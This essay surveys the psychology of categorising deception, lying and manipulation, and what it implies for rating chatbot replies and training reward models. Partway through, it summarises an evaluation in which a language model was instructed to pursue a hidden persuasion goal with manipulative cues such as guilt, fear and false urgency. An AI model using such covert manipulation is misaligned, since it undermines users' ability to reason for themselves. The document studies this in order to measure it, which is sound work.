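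In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou identified three influences on such ratings. The first is *central tendency*, or how much something resembles the other members of its category. A robin, for example, is more like most birds than a penguin is. The second is how often people meet the thing as a member of that category, which is why Omar put the haircut lie first. The third is how close the thing comes to an *ideal*, a feature that would best serve the category's purpose. The ideal food to eat on a diet may have no calories, even if no real food is like that. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* reports that in categories people put together for a purpose, closeness to the ideal predicted typicality but resemblance to the other members did not.

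The best examples of words for character may be extreme cases, as they are for diet foods. *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?* (Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, 2019) illustrates Barsalou's view with a person who gives all their income to charity and so represents "generous person" better than someone who gives 1%. If "deceptive" works the same way, people asked for good examples will choose the forger over the woman who tells a white lie about a haircut. A developer who built a training set from their top choices would then have plenty of fraud and little of the everyday evasion that a chatbot is more likely to produce.

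Kim and Murphy (2011) doubted that ideals matter this much. They suspected that people asked for "the best example" sometimes hear a request for "the best one", and so pick an ideal member without thinking it representative. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes report that in Kim and Murphy's studies, which were designed to avoid this confusion, adults consistently treated average members as representative, even in categories with a clear purpose. According to Dieciuc and Folstein, when Kim and Murphy asked participants to take on different points of view, this changed what participants considered ideal but not what they considered typical.

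Raters asked to rank examples of a bad quality could misunderstand the task in two ways. They might take "the best deception" to mean the most skilful one or the least wicked one, and with either reading they would produce an orderly ranking of the wrong thing.

Foster-Hanson and Rhodes avoided the problem by giving people two tasks. Participants saw five animals of one kind that differed in a single feature, such as cheetahs of different speeds or skunks of different stinkiness. Some awarded a gold star to the best one. Others chose one for a book that would teach a visitor from another planet about the animal. Young children tended to choose extreme animals as representative, and only gradually came to prefer average ones as they got older. But when the researchers invented new animals and explained that the varying feature met a need of the species, participants of all ages chose extreme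 examples. Purpose can therefore affect which example adults choose, even when they aren't asked for "the best". A developer could adapt the teaching task by asking raters which reply they would show to someone learning English who wants to know what "manipulative" means.

Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel (2006), in *Ideals Aren't Always Typical*, compared two wordings of a question about the same pictures. Each picture showed an octagon overlapping a square, and 90 students learned by trial and error to sort the pictures into two categories. For some students, one category contained the pictures in which the octagon was larger than the square. The students then judged 128 pairs, with one group asked "which of these is more typical?" and the other "which of these is a better example?" In the most informative pairs, both pictures belonged to the same category, but one resembled those from training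 and the other exaggerated the difference between the shapes. Students asked for the better example strongly preferred the exaggerated picture, while those asked for the more typical one split almost evenly.

Kim and Murphy's objection seems weaker here because it is hard to see what would make one octagon nicer than another. However, the word "better" may still have nudged students towards the extreme.

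The even split also hid a disagreement between students. Most students in the "typical" group chose consistently, some preferring the familiar-looking picture and others the exaggerated one. Kittur and colleagues could see this only because each student judged many pairs. With one answer per student, the split would have looked as if neither picture was clearly more typical.

When only one picture in a pair belonged to the category, both groups strongly preferred it, even if its shapes were an unfamiliar size. Kittur and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether something is a member and only then consider how good a member it is. The result is some evidence that membership and typicality are separate judgments, at least for shapes that students have just learned to sort.

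The choice of raters can matter as much as the wording. Kittur and colleagues describe earlier research in which tree experts rated trees by how close they came to an ideal, while novices relied on things like familiarity. Fraud investigators and ordinary users might differ similarly when rating deceptive messages. Context matters too. Psychologists have disagreed about whether typicality is stable or changes completely from one context to the next. Dieciuc and Folstein think both sides are partly right, because people have a fairly stable knowledge of which features go together but draw on different parts of it for different tasks. People might see a false claim that only one room is left as an unremarkable example of deception in general but as the standard example on a hotel booking site. Anyone asking raters about a chatbot's replies should therefore tell them where the user would see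 those replies.

### Grading exact categories

Ratings of deception that run from 1 to 7 don't show that the word is vague or that no exact definition would fit it. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) showed that people give graded ratings even to examples of a category they consider well defined. Participants agreed that "odd number" is such a category, but rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though 447 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, just as 3 does. According to Kittur and colleagues, participants also rated a mother as a better example of a female than a princess.

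People can therefore know and accept a rule and still rate some cases that satisfy it as better examples than others. This weakens one argument from the study of basic needs, in which raters found some needs to be much better examples than others. Those ratings fit Pölzler and Hannikainen's view that people store the concept as examples, but they would also fit the view that people have a definition they seldom put into words. Similarly, even if a company's labelling policy defined deception precisely, its raters would probably still find a flat lie a better example than a misleading truth.

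The odd-number result leaves open whether "deception" has an exact boundary. To test that, a researcher has to ask people whether each example belongs to the category, preferably more than once. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 students decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, in two separate sessions. The students agreed with one another, and across sessions, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries. That is a reasonable reading, though the students may also have become careless with the hard items when answering 540 questions twice.

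The same test would be easy to run on "deceptive". Raters could label a set of borderline replies, then label them again a month later. Raters who change their minds about the gearbox answer probably have no firm boundary there. If raters repeat their own labels but disagree with each other, each has a firm boundary, and they need to agree on which one to use.

### Why an order gives no boundary

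Lena and Tom both put the five cases in the order that Omar gave for "most clearly deception": statements, mileage, haircut, gearbox, party. Lena counts only the first two as deception, because she thinks the haircut lie is good manners and what the seller said about his car was true. Tom counts all of them except the party. They give the same answer for all ten pairs when they compare the cases, but disagree about the haircut and the gearbox when they label the cases one by one.

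More comparisons wouldn't locate the boundary. It could fall in any of six places, from above the top case to below the bottom one, and the ten answers are consistent with all six. A reward model trained on those answers can't locate it either, because its formula uses only the differences between scores. If a developer only wants an assistant to prefer the less deceptive of two replies, the order may be enough. A filter that blocks deceptive replies also needs a cut-off, which has to come from other evidence.

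Once the order is known, a researcher can find one person's boundary with a few questions. The researcher asks Lena whether the middle case is deception, then asks about the middle case in the part that must still contain the boundary, and so on. If she answers consistently, three yes-or-no questions are enough for five cases and seven for a hundred. Like the students who wavered over bookends, she may answer inconsistently near the boundary, so it would be wise to repeat the questions there.

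Tse and Haslam (2023), in *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts*, provide data on people who draw the line at different places in the same ordered set of examples. They wrote five descriptions for each of ten mental disorders, ranging from clearly too mild for a diagnosis to clearly severe enough. In a pilot study with 201 Americans, average agreement that the person described had a disorder rose with each step in severity for all ten disorders. In the main study, 502 Americans answered yes or no to every description.

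On average, participants counted 3.3 of the five descriptions of depression as a disorder, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.6. Gambling had almost the same average but a standard deviation of 1.9, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 5. The standard deviation for schizophrenia was only 0.9. Tse and Haslam also picked out the description of each disorder that divided participants most evenly. For depression, 53% said the person described had a disorder, and for gambling 45% did.

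The shared order comes from group averages in the pilot study, and each page of the main study listed the descriptions from most to least severe, so the results don't show that every participant would have produced this order unprompted. Even when participants saw the same scale of severity, they stopped at different points on it.

People were also fairly consistent in how strict they were. Those who said yes to many descriptions of one disorder tended to do so for others, and a single factor accounted for 39% of the variation across the ten sets. If raters of chatbot replies are similarly consistent, a developer could give them all a few shared cases, estimate each rater's strictness and adjust for it. But how strict people are about depression may not do much to predict how strict they are about deception.

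### How far people stretch a word

McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, looked for such leniency across the words "bullying", "mental disorder", "prejudice" and "trauma". Their scale consists of 40 short stories, ten for each word. In one of the candidate stories, Arlene's colleagues sometimes play pranks on her even though she has asked them to stop. In another, fifteen-year-old Danny has trouble making friends after his family moves. Participants rate from 1 to 6 how much they agree with a statement such as "I believe this is an example of bullying". A higher average rating counts as a broader concept.

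McGrath and Haslam chose the 40 stories from 66 by testing them on half of a sample of 350 Americans, then checked the result on the other half. They tried the finished scale on 301 more Americans and on 341 psychology undergraduates from another country. In the first study, the average rating was 4.58 for the bullying stories and 3.53 for the mental disorder stories. The two sets contain different stories, and there is no common measure to ensure that, for example, Arlene's pranks are as marginal a case of bullying as another character's stage fright is of mental disorder. The scale can therefore be used to compare people but not words, so the higher average for bullying doesn't show that people understand that word more broadly.

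An average rating can also hide which examples a person counts as instances of a concept. Someone who rates all ten bullying stories 4 has the same average as someone who rates five of them 6 and the other five 2. But the first person mildly agrees that all ten are bullying, while the second accepts only five. Counting yes-or-no answers, as Tse and Haslam did, would distinguish the two.

In all three studies, people who applied one word broadly tended to apply the others broadly too. The correlations between pairs of words ranged from 0.23 to 0.50, so even the most strongly correlated pair shared only about a quarter of its variation. The scale doesn't include "harmful" or "manipulative", but the modest correlations are a reason to measure a rater's strictness separately for each word.

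McGrath and Haslam also asked whether some people have broad categories of every kind. They gave participants 17 marginal cases unrelated to harm, such as whether chess is a sport and whether yeast is an animal. People who said yes more often had slightly broader harm concepts in the second study and slightly narrower ones in the third. McGrath and Haslam take this as evidence that having a broad concept of harm is a separate trait. The comparison is weak, though, because yeast is a fungus, and a person who calls it an animal may have a clear idea of what an animal is but be wrong about yeast.

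Among the 301 Americans, politics and moral outlook were better predictors. People with more liberal views had broader concepts of harm, as did people who gave harm more weight in their moral judgments. A statistical model that included these and several other traits explained about a third of the differences between people. Among the students, a model with a partly different set of traits explained only 12%, and liberal views did not contribute independently. Women had broader concepts than men in both studies, scoring 4.22 to men's 4.04 in one and 4.31 to 4.04 in the other. Changing the mix of raters may therefore shift the labels somewhat, but balancing it by gender and politics would leave most of the disagreement.

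The scale grew out of Haslam's theory of *concept creep*, which holds that many of psychology's words for harm have broadened in meaning over recent decades. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* explains that in the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated and intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful child. People now also use it for single incidents, unintentional behaviour, and aggression by adults against colleagues. Haslam distinguishes *horizontal* creep, the spread to new kinds of cases such as those in the workplace or on social media, from *vertical* creep, the spread to milder cases.

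*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes an analysis of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. Words such as "bullying", "harassment" and "trauma" became more frequent, and some harm concepts broadened. "Addiction", for instance, became less associated with substances and more associated with behaviour such as gaming. Frequency alone would be weak evidence of broadening, since psychologists might write more about trauma without changing what they mean by it. The change in what "addiction" is associated with is more direct evidence, but it comes from academic writing and may not match how crowdworkers use the word.

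If ordinary speakers had been broadening the meanings of these words for decades, we might expect older people to have narrower concepts. McGrath and Haslam found no link between age and concept breadth in their second study, and suggest that people may adjust their concepts as norms change. Tse and Haslam later found, however, that younger people had broader concepts of mental disorder.

McGrath and Haslam write that some people welcome the trend as growing concern for suffering that others used to ignore, while some see it as oversensitivity that turns people into fragile victims. A developer with labels from both ten years ago and today faces a version of this dispute. Vertical creep can move the boundary down without changing the order of the examples, so Lena could come to share Tom's view of the haircut and the gearbox without changing any of her ten comparisons. A reward model trained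 only on those comparisons would learn the same scores before and after she changed her mind.

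## Experiments that vary one feature of a case at a time

Lena says that the gearbox answer wasn't deception because the seller's words were true. She may be wrong about her own reasons. The gearbox answer also differs from the forged statements in that the seller spoke only once and the buyer lost far less money. To check, a researcher can write two versions of the sale that differ only in whether the car really started every morning last winter. If Lena calls the seller's answer deception only in the version where it didn't, the truth of his words matters to her.

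Psychologists call such a short story a *vignette*. In a *factorial* design, the researcher writes a version for every combination of the features of interest, so two features need four versions and ten need 1,024. A feature's weight is the average change in people's answers when the researcher adds that feature and changes nothing else. A feature's effect can depend on which other features are present. For example, an intention to deceive might change people's answers a lot when the speaker says something false but only a little when he says something true. The features then *interact*, and a single weight would hide this. The experiments below measured human judgments, and none of them went on to train a reward model.

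### Three features of a lie

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay used this design in *Prototype Semantics* (1981) to study the word "lie". They proposed that a typical lie has three features, which are that the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. The invented cases below show the eight combinations of these features. In each case, a man selling a car tells the buyer that it has never been in a crash.

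| Case | False | Disbelieved | Meant to deceive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | He knows about a crash and hides it. |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | He wrongly believes there was a crash and tries to hide it. |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | He has never heard of the crash, and says this to distract from a failing engine. |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | He knows about the crash, and so does the buyer, who was in the passenger seat. |
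| E | No | No | Yes | There was no crash, and he says this to distract from a failing engine. |
| F | No | Yes | No | He wrongly believes there was a crash, and thinks the buyer believes it too. |
| G | Yes | No | No | He has never heard of the crash and answers in good faith. |
| H | No | No | No | There was no crash, and he answers in good faith. |

Coleman and Kay wrote a different story for each combination of features and asked people whether the character had lied. To find out which features mattered most, they compared stories that differed in exactly two of them. Cases B and C are one such pair. The seller means to deceive in both, but B has disbelief without falsity and C has falsity without disbelief, so anyone who finds B the clearer lie gives disbelief more weight than falsity. With three features, there are six pairs like this, in which each story has one feature the other lacks.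 hellog (2016), a Japanese blog on the history of English, quotes Coleman and Kay's conclusion that disbelief consistently mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity. The blog adds that speakers draw the boundary of lying in different places but roughly agree on what a typical lie is and how far a case departs from it, much as Lena and Tom do with deception.

In the story that corresponds to case B, a girl who wants to miss a test tells her mother that she is ill, and it turns out that she is. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) reports that 70% of participants judged her statement a lie, although it was true.

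Many English speakers would probably define a lie as a false statement, much as Marta first defined deception. By that definition, the girl didn't lie, but the seller in case G, who passes on a mistake in good faith, did. People judge both cases the opposite way. In a later experiment, only about 10% of participants called an honestly meant false statement a lie. Coleman and Kay's ranking therefore describes how people apply the word, not this definition of it. A developer who wrote the definition into a rubric would have raters count every factual slip by a chatbot as a lie.

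The ranking may reflect more than the three features, because each of Coleman and Kay's stories had its own characters and setting. A girl who dreads a test may get more sympathy than an adult who cheats a friend. Readers may also assume a feature is present when the researcher has left it out. Case D is what philosophers call a bald-faced lie, one that can't fool anybody because everyone knows the truth. According to Kneer, experiments have found that most people call such statements lies but also say that the speaker intends to deceive.

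The order of the features may not hold in every language either. Spanish, Arabic and Hungarian speakers put disbelief first as well, but Adha, using Coleman and Kay's method in a doctoral dissertation, did not find all three features in *bohong*, the Indonesian word for "lie". Adha did the study because most of the definitions and experiments come from Western cultures.

### Robots that lie

Kneer avoided the problem of mismatched stories by changing single sentences in one story. A hotel guest asks the receptionist, Ken, whether he can speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. In half of the versions, the manager was in her office. In the other half, she had left the hotel without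 Ken knowing, so his statement was true by accident. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks.

When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a person or a robot. When it was true by accident, 75% said the person had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants blamed the two about equally. The clearest difference was that they were less willing to say the robot had meant to deceive when its statement happened to be true.

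Kneer asked separately whether Ken had intended to deceive the guest and whether he had actually done so. In every version, roughly three in four participants or more said that he had intended to. But fewer than 20% said that he had actually deceived the guest when the statement was true by accident, compared with nearly everyone when it was false. So whether a statement is false has little effect on whether people call it a lie but a large effect on whether they say it actually deceived someone, though the word "actually" may have drawn participants' attention to the outcome. A developer who asks raters whether an assistant lied, tried to deceive the user or deceived the user should expect different labels from each question.

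Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, compared three kinds of robot deception. Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories. In the first, a care robot tells Maria, who has Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In the second, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday home. In the third, a shop robot complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, although it can't feel anything.

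| Robot | Participants who called it deceptive | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 55% | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Cleaning robot | 73% | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Shop robot | 55% | 60.4 | −39.3 |

Participants found the care robot's lie to Maria and the shop robot's fake soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the fake soreness. A reward model trained on approval would therefore favour the lie, while one trained on deceptiveness would penalise both about equally.

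Surprisingly, only 55% called the care robot's answer deceptive, even though the robot had the information that the husband was dead. Perhaps people were reluctant to call a kind act deceptive, or some doubted that a care robot can deceive anyone. Rosero and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because their three stories also differ in the setting, the victim and the stakes. A factorial version would have a robot and a human nurse say the same words, each with either a kind or a selfish motive.

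Participants didn't always judge the behaviour the researchers had in mind. When asked which behaviour they had been thinking of, between 60% and 72% explicitly named the intended one. In the cleaning robot's story, 111 of the 161 participants also said the owner or manager of the house had been deceptive. People who label a chatbot's reply may also be judging the company behind it.

### Lies without false statements

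A speaker can plant a false belief without stating anything false. *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Anna, who texts her classmate Billy to ask whether he has revised for tomorrow's maths exam. There is no exam, but she wants him to believe there is. The philosopher Andreas Stokke has argued that such questions can be misleading but can't be lies, because the speaker doesn't say the false thing. In the paper's first experiment, however, 242 ordinary speakers gave yes-or-no answers about eight such questions, and between 72% and 97% said that the speaker had lied, depending on the story and on whether the survey also asked about misleading and deceiving.

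To test whether people simply call every kind of trickery a lie, Viebahn and colleagues gave another 214 people four of these questions mixed with four true but misleading remarks and four deceptive actions. In one action, a man packs his bags and leaves in a taxi so that a tiresome neighbour will think he has gone on a journey. Among participants asked only about lying, 90% to 97% called the questions lies, compared with 27% to 69% for the misleading remarks and 37% to 50% for the actions.

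The other participants could also say that the character had misled or deceived someone. With these options, the share who called the case a lie fell from 69% to 45% for one misleading remark and from 46% to 30% for the taxi trick, but hardly changed for the questions. If a labelling form offers "lie" as its only critical label, raters will probably use it for some cases that they would rather call misleading.

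The gearbox answer resembles the misleading remarks. Participants were divided over whether those remarks were lies but clearly judged them to be deceptive, so Lena is probably in the minority when she says the seller didn't deceive the buyer.

Experiments on false explanations changed only the speaker's intention and kept the statement and the speaker's disbelief in it the same. In one story, a physics teacher tells primary school pupils that electrons travel around the nucleus in circular orbits, which he knows is wrong. In one version he says this because a more accurate account would confuse them, and in the other because he wants to deceive them. Of the participants, 32% agreed that the well-meaning teacher was lying, and 70% agreed that the deceitful one was. For a similar story about the orbits of the planets, the figures were 57% and 90%.

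When the researchers left out the teacher's intention, people judged him about as leniently as the well-meaning one, apparently because they assume that teachers mean well. Before using "lie" as a label for answers that a chatbot simplifies for a ten-year-old, a developer would need to find out whether people would extend the same trust to the chatbot.

### Two explanations of a split vote

When about half the participants call a true but misleading remark a lie, there are two possible explanations. Participants may have different concepts of lying, only some of which cover true remarks. Or they may all have much the same concept but be torn about this case, so that any of them could have answered either way. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception*, call the first explanation disagreement and the second conflict, and they designed an experiment to tell them apart.

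Philosophers disagree about whether a person who deceives herself must have known the truth beforehand, must intend to deceive herself, and must end up believing the falsehood. One story in the experiments is about Beth, whose father has died. He preferred her brothers' company, but she dwells on the photographs that show his affection for her. The versions of the story differ in whether she knows deep down that he preferred her brothers, whether she wants to make herself believe that she was his favourite, and whether she comes to believe it.

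In the first experiment, 160 people rated stories like Beth's from 0 (certainly not self-deception) to 100 (certainly self-deception). Ending up with the false belief added 13.9 points to the rating, having known the truth added 7.7, and intending to acquire the false belief added 6.0. The average rating was above 50 for every combination of these features, even when all three were absent, so no feature looked necessary for self-deception.

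Intention might have added more than six points if participants had believed what the stories said about it. As a check, participants also rated how far the characters wanted to make themselves believe the falsehood. The average rating was 89 when the story said they wanted to and 68 when it said they didn't. Many participants evidently didn't accept the denial, so the experiment compared a strong impression of intention with a weaker one.

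A second experiment, with 304 people, varied the reason for the false belief. Ratings were 10.5 points higher when the characters had a motive for their belief than when outside circumstances, such as missing photographs, had misled them.

These averages could still have come from several groups of people, each with its own strict definition. To test this, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen's third experiment had 110 people each answer yes or no to 48 cases, with 16 combinations of features in each of three stories. They fitted two kinds of statistical model to each person's answers. In a *classical* model, the person applies a single test, such as "biased thinking that leads to a false belief", and the chance of a yes jumps when a case passes it. In a *prototype* model, each feature raises the chance of a yes, and no single feature is required.

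One of the prototype models, which described ten of the participants, was

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.47 × prior knowledge + 2.13 × bias + 2.33 × intention + 3.58 × false belief − 5.70)))

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all four features, the chance of a yes is 98%. With only bias and a false belief, it is 50%. A person who fits this model has no private definition that settles such a case, so she might say yes to one story and no to another with the same features. By comparison, in one of the classical models, which described nine participants, the chance of a yes is about 80% when both bias and a false belief are present and 15% otherwise.

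A prototype model fitted clearly better than a classical model for 49 of the 110 participants, and the classical model fitted clearly better for 13. For the other 48, the difference in fit was too small to favor either model. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen conclude that a majority of people have a prototype concept of self-deception, but this comparison falls slightly short of showing that, since 49 is only 45% of 110. A second test supports their conclusion better, because the prototype model captured something that the classical model missed for 58% of participants, while the reverse was true for 32%. The experiment gives little support to the idea that split votes on self-deception come mainly from groups of people who define it differently.

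The difference matters for a reward model because a score near the middle describes a chatbot's reply fairly if individual raters are torn about it, and collecting more answers will then make the score more precise. If the raters belong to two camps, the same score matches nobody's view. A developer can find out which is true by having each rater judge many replies built from the same few features. It would also help to ask each rater for a definition, as Isern-Mas and Hannikainen did in their first two experiments. The developer could then compare that definition with how the rater judges the replies.

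### Which features to vary for manipulation

Researchers who study lying can start from Coleman and Kay's three features, but those who study manipulation have several competing accounts to start from. One is that manipulation is covert, so the target doesn't notice the influence. Another is that it bypasses the target's reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. A third focuses on pressure short of force, and a fourth on harm to the target.

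Each account has trouble with some cases. A mother who sighs that she'll just spend Christmas alone is openly putting pressure on her son. A salesman who gives ten true arguments for a product and leaves out the one against it appeals to reason throughout. Flattery involves no pressure. And a woman who scares her husband into giving up smoking with a made-up statistic has probably done him good, but many people would still say she manipulated him.

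*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It distinguishes this from rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and leaves the person free to weigh the evidence. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation and excludes coercion, which forcibly restricts people's options.

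Akbulut and colleagues hold that the process of manipulation, as Google DeepMind defines it, always does some harm because it fails to respect the person's autonomy. The outcome is harmful only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that invented a deadline to sell a harmless vitamin would be manipulative by Google DeepMind's definition, but the Act would probably not prohibit it.

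To measure the process, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model's replies contained any of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people or groups, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They took the cues from an earlier taxonomy and prioritized these eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Some of the cues are easy to notice, so anyone who thinks manipulation must be covert would reject them.

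The evaluation involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the conversations about public policy, the model had a hidden goal of changing the participant's mind. When its instructions also told it to use manipulative cues, an AI judge found them in 30.3% of its replies. When its instructions gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive, the judge found them in 8.8%. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. As with Ken at the hotel desk, people need to be asked separately whether there was an attempt and whether it succeeded.

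These results don't show which cues would lead ordinary people to call a reply manipulative, but a factorial experiment could. Suppose a chatbot persuades a user to open a savings account. In different versions, it could reveal its goal or hide it, give sound reasons or play on her fears, press for an answer tonight or let her wait, and leave her better or worse off. Each of these four features corresponds to one of the four accounts of manipulation, and the 16 combinations would vary them independently. If hiding the goal changed people's verdicts much more than the outcome did, covertness would be the better guide to how they use the word. The same experiment could include influence that the eight cues leave out, such as cheerful new topics that keep a lonely user from ending the conversation.

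### Whether wrongness makes people see harm

A researcher studying the word "harmful" might want to vary whether a harmless act is wrong. This is hard to do if, as *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward, 2014) argues, people who see a wrong tend to see a victim as well. The paper's five studies used acts that many people condemn although nobody obviously gets hurt. Participants perceived victims in these acts, even when they had to answer quickly. Thinking about the acts also brought harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering.

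The quick answers matter because the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had argued instead that people condemn some acts by intuition and only afterwards look for a harm to justify the verdict. If that search took deliberate effort, people in a hurry should have found fewer victims. Supporters of Haidt's view can still reply that an act may bring harm to mind even though people condemn it for another reason, such as disgust or a sense of disrespect.

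*The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman, 2015) re-examines the best-known story about a harmless wrong, in which a brother and sister secretly have sex once. In the story, no harm comes of it, but many participants didn't believe this. Their expectation of harm may have led them to judge the act wrong, whereas Gray and colleagues propose the reverse. Both effects could occur, and an experiment that shows only that the two judgments go together can't measure how strong each effect is.

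Either direction causes the same difficulty for a reward model. A rater who disapproves of a chatbot's erotic story may sincerely label it "harmful" without being able to say who gets hurt. If a developer wants the label to mean damage to someone, they could ask raters separately whether a reply is wrong, whether it does harm and to whom. Separate questions wouldn't stop one judgment from influencing the other, but they would show how closely the two are correlated. These studies used descriptions of human acts, so the effect on judgments of chatbot replies could be larger or smaller.

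### From stories to chatbot replies

A factorial experiment can measure the effects of only the features its designers include. Coleman and Kay's three features don't include kindness, yet many people who read about Maria justified the robot's lie by saying that it spared her pain. To choose features for a study of manipulation, a researcher could first collect free lists of what makes a message manipulative and then vary the most common answers in vignettes.

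A harder problem is that vignettes tell readers what the speaker thinks. Kneer's participants read that Ken thinks the manager is in her office, even when Ken is a robot. A person who labels chatbot replies usually has only the conversation. If a chatbot says that a shop opens at nine when it opens at ten, the rater can look up the opening hours but can't see whether the system had the right time stored. The seller says the same false words to the buyer in cases A and G, but the experiments suggest that nearly everyone would call A a lie and hardly anyone would call G one, because they know what the seller believes in each case.

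Raters who don't know what a speaker intended have to guess, and their guesses may depend on who is speaking. People assumed a teacher had good intentions when the story didn't mention any, and they attributed to Beth an intention that the story denied. Two raters could therefore agree about what a lie is and still label the same reply differently, because one trusts chatbots and the other doesn't.

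One remedy is to ask about features that raters can check, such as whether a statement is false and whether an attentive user would form a false belief. Another is to give raters more information. Akbulut and colleagues knew that their model had a covert goal because they had written it into the model's instructions. A developer could show one group of raters only the conversations and another group the same conversations with the model's instructions. Comparing the two groups' labels would show how much raters' judgments depend on knowing those instructions.

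## What people endorse after reflection

Even a rater who can see the chatbot's instructions may give a label that she would later take back. She may have skimmed the reply, or applied a rule that she would drop if someone showed her its consequences. Free lists, rankings and vignettes record what people say about a word when a researcher asks. A developer who wants a reward model to reflect meanings that people stand by also needs to know which of those answers people would still give after further thought.

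### Three concepts of manipulation

In *What Are We Talking About?*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2005) describes a school district where any pupil who arrives after the 8.25 bell is officially "tardy", and too many tardy marks can lead to suspension. One morning, when the family was running late, her son told her not to worry. He explained that nobody is ever tardy on Wednesdays, because his teacher doesn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period.

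Haslanger calls the district's explicit, public rule the *manifest* concept and the rule people follow in practice the *operative* concept. Under the operative concept in this classroom, a pupil is tardy if he arrives much after 8.25 on four days of the week, or after 9.00 on Wednesdays. Haslanger points out that saying the boy really was tardy, and that his teacher failed to record it, simply favours the official definition. Neither rule settles what the school *should* count as tardy. Deciding that means asking why the school records lateness and which definition would best serve that purpose. Haslanger calls this an ameliorative project, and in later work she calls its result the *target* concept.

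The manifest, operative and target concepts of "manipulation" can differ in the same way. Suppose a company's labelling guide defines manipulation as hidden influence that bypasses the user's reason. This is the manifest concept. The company's raters, who have 40 seconds for each reply, tick "manipulative" when a chatbot pushes a product or threatens the user, but almost never when it is warm. Their ticks reveal the operative concept. If the company uses the label to protect people's ability to make up their own minds, the target concept should probably include a chatbot raising friendly new topics to keep a lonely user from saying goodnight. The guide's definition arguably covers this already, but the raters rarely mark it as manipulative. A reward model trained on their ticks will learn the operative concept, regardless of the definition in the guide.

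Marta's stated definition and the concept she applies correspond to the first two, but for one person. An operative concept can also depend on circumstances outside people's minds, such as the time a teacher hands in a sheet or how long a rater has to read. A target concept differs from an endorsed meaning because Marta could stand by a definition that serves no good purpose, and most people could reject one that serves its purpose well.

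Haslanger also distinguishes two ways of studying the concepts people already have. In a conceptual project, people compare their principles with their verdicts on cases and adjust both until they fit, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. In a descriptive project, researchers collect clear cases and investigate what they have in common. The answer can be something nobody expected, as when chemists discovered that water is H₂O. A descriptive study of manipulation might find that the clear cases share an effect on users that no rater had mentioned. In such a project, Haslanger treats speakers' intuitions about when to use the word as secondary. Diaz-Leon, in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, objects to setting ordinary intuitions aside. The objection has some force for safety labels, because users who hear that a chatbot is "not manipulative" will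 understand the word as they use it themselves.

### Words with two senses

People can seem to change their minds about a word when they have only switched between two of its senses. In 2013, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some words express *dual character concepts*, which give people two ways of deciding what belongs to a category, one based on concrete features and the other on an abstract value. A woman who runs experiments for a living but doesn't care whether her results are correct is a scientist in the first sense, but many people would also say she isn't a true scientist. An experiment in *Dual Character Concepts in Social Cognition* (2017) suggests that, for social roles, the second sense concerns a person's commitment to the role's idealised function.

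The word "human" may work like this too. In an earlier study by the philosopher Ben Phillips, participants tended to agree that an evil man called Jim was human in a biological sense but "not a true human after all", and to say the reverse about a kind alien called Xanthon. To test whether "true human" is just a way of praising someone, Phillips asked 204 people about two more characters in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*. Michael has never done anything immoral, while William tries to do right but has sometimes lied or cheated. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated Michael the more ideal human, at 75.7 to William's 56.3, but rated William higher as a true human, at 83.8 to Michael's 64.8.

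Changing one adjective therefore reversed the order of the two men. The second rating less clearly reflects a moral value. Participants may have found William more human because he is more typical, since most humans lie now and then. Phillips and Plunkett (2023; a different Phillips) doubt that psychologists need a special class of dual character concepts, and think that much more general features of language use probably explain the findings.

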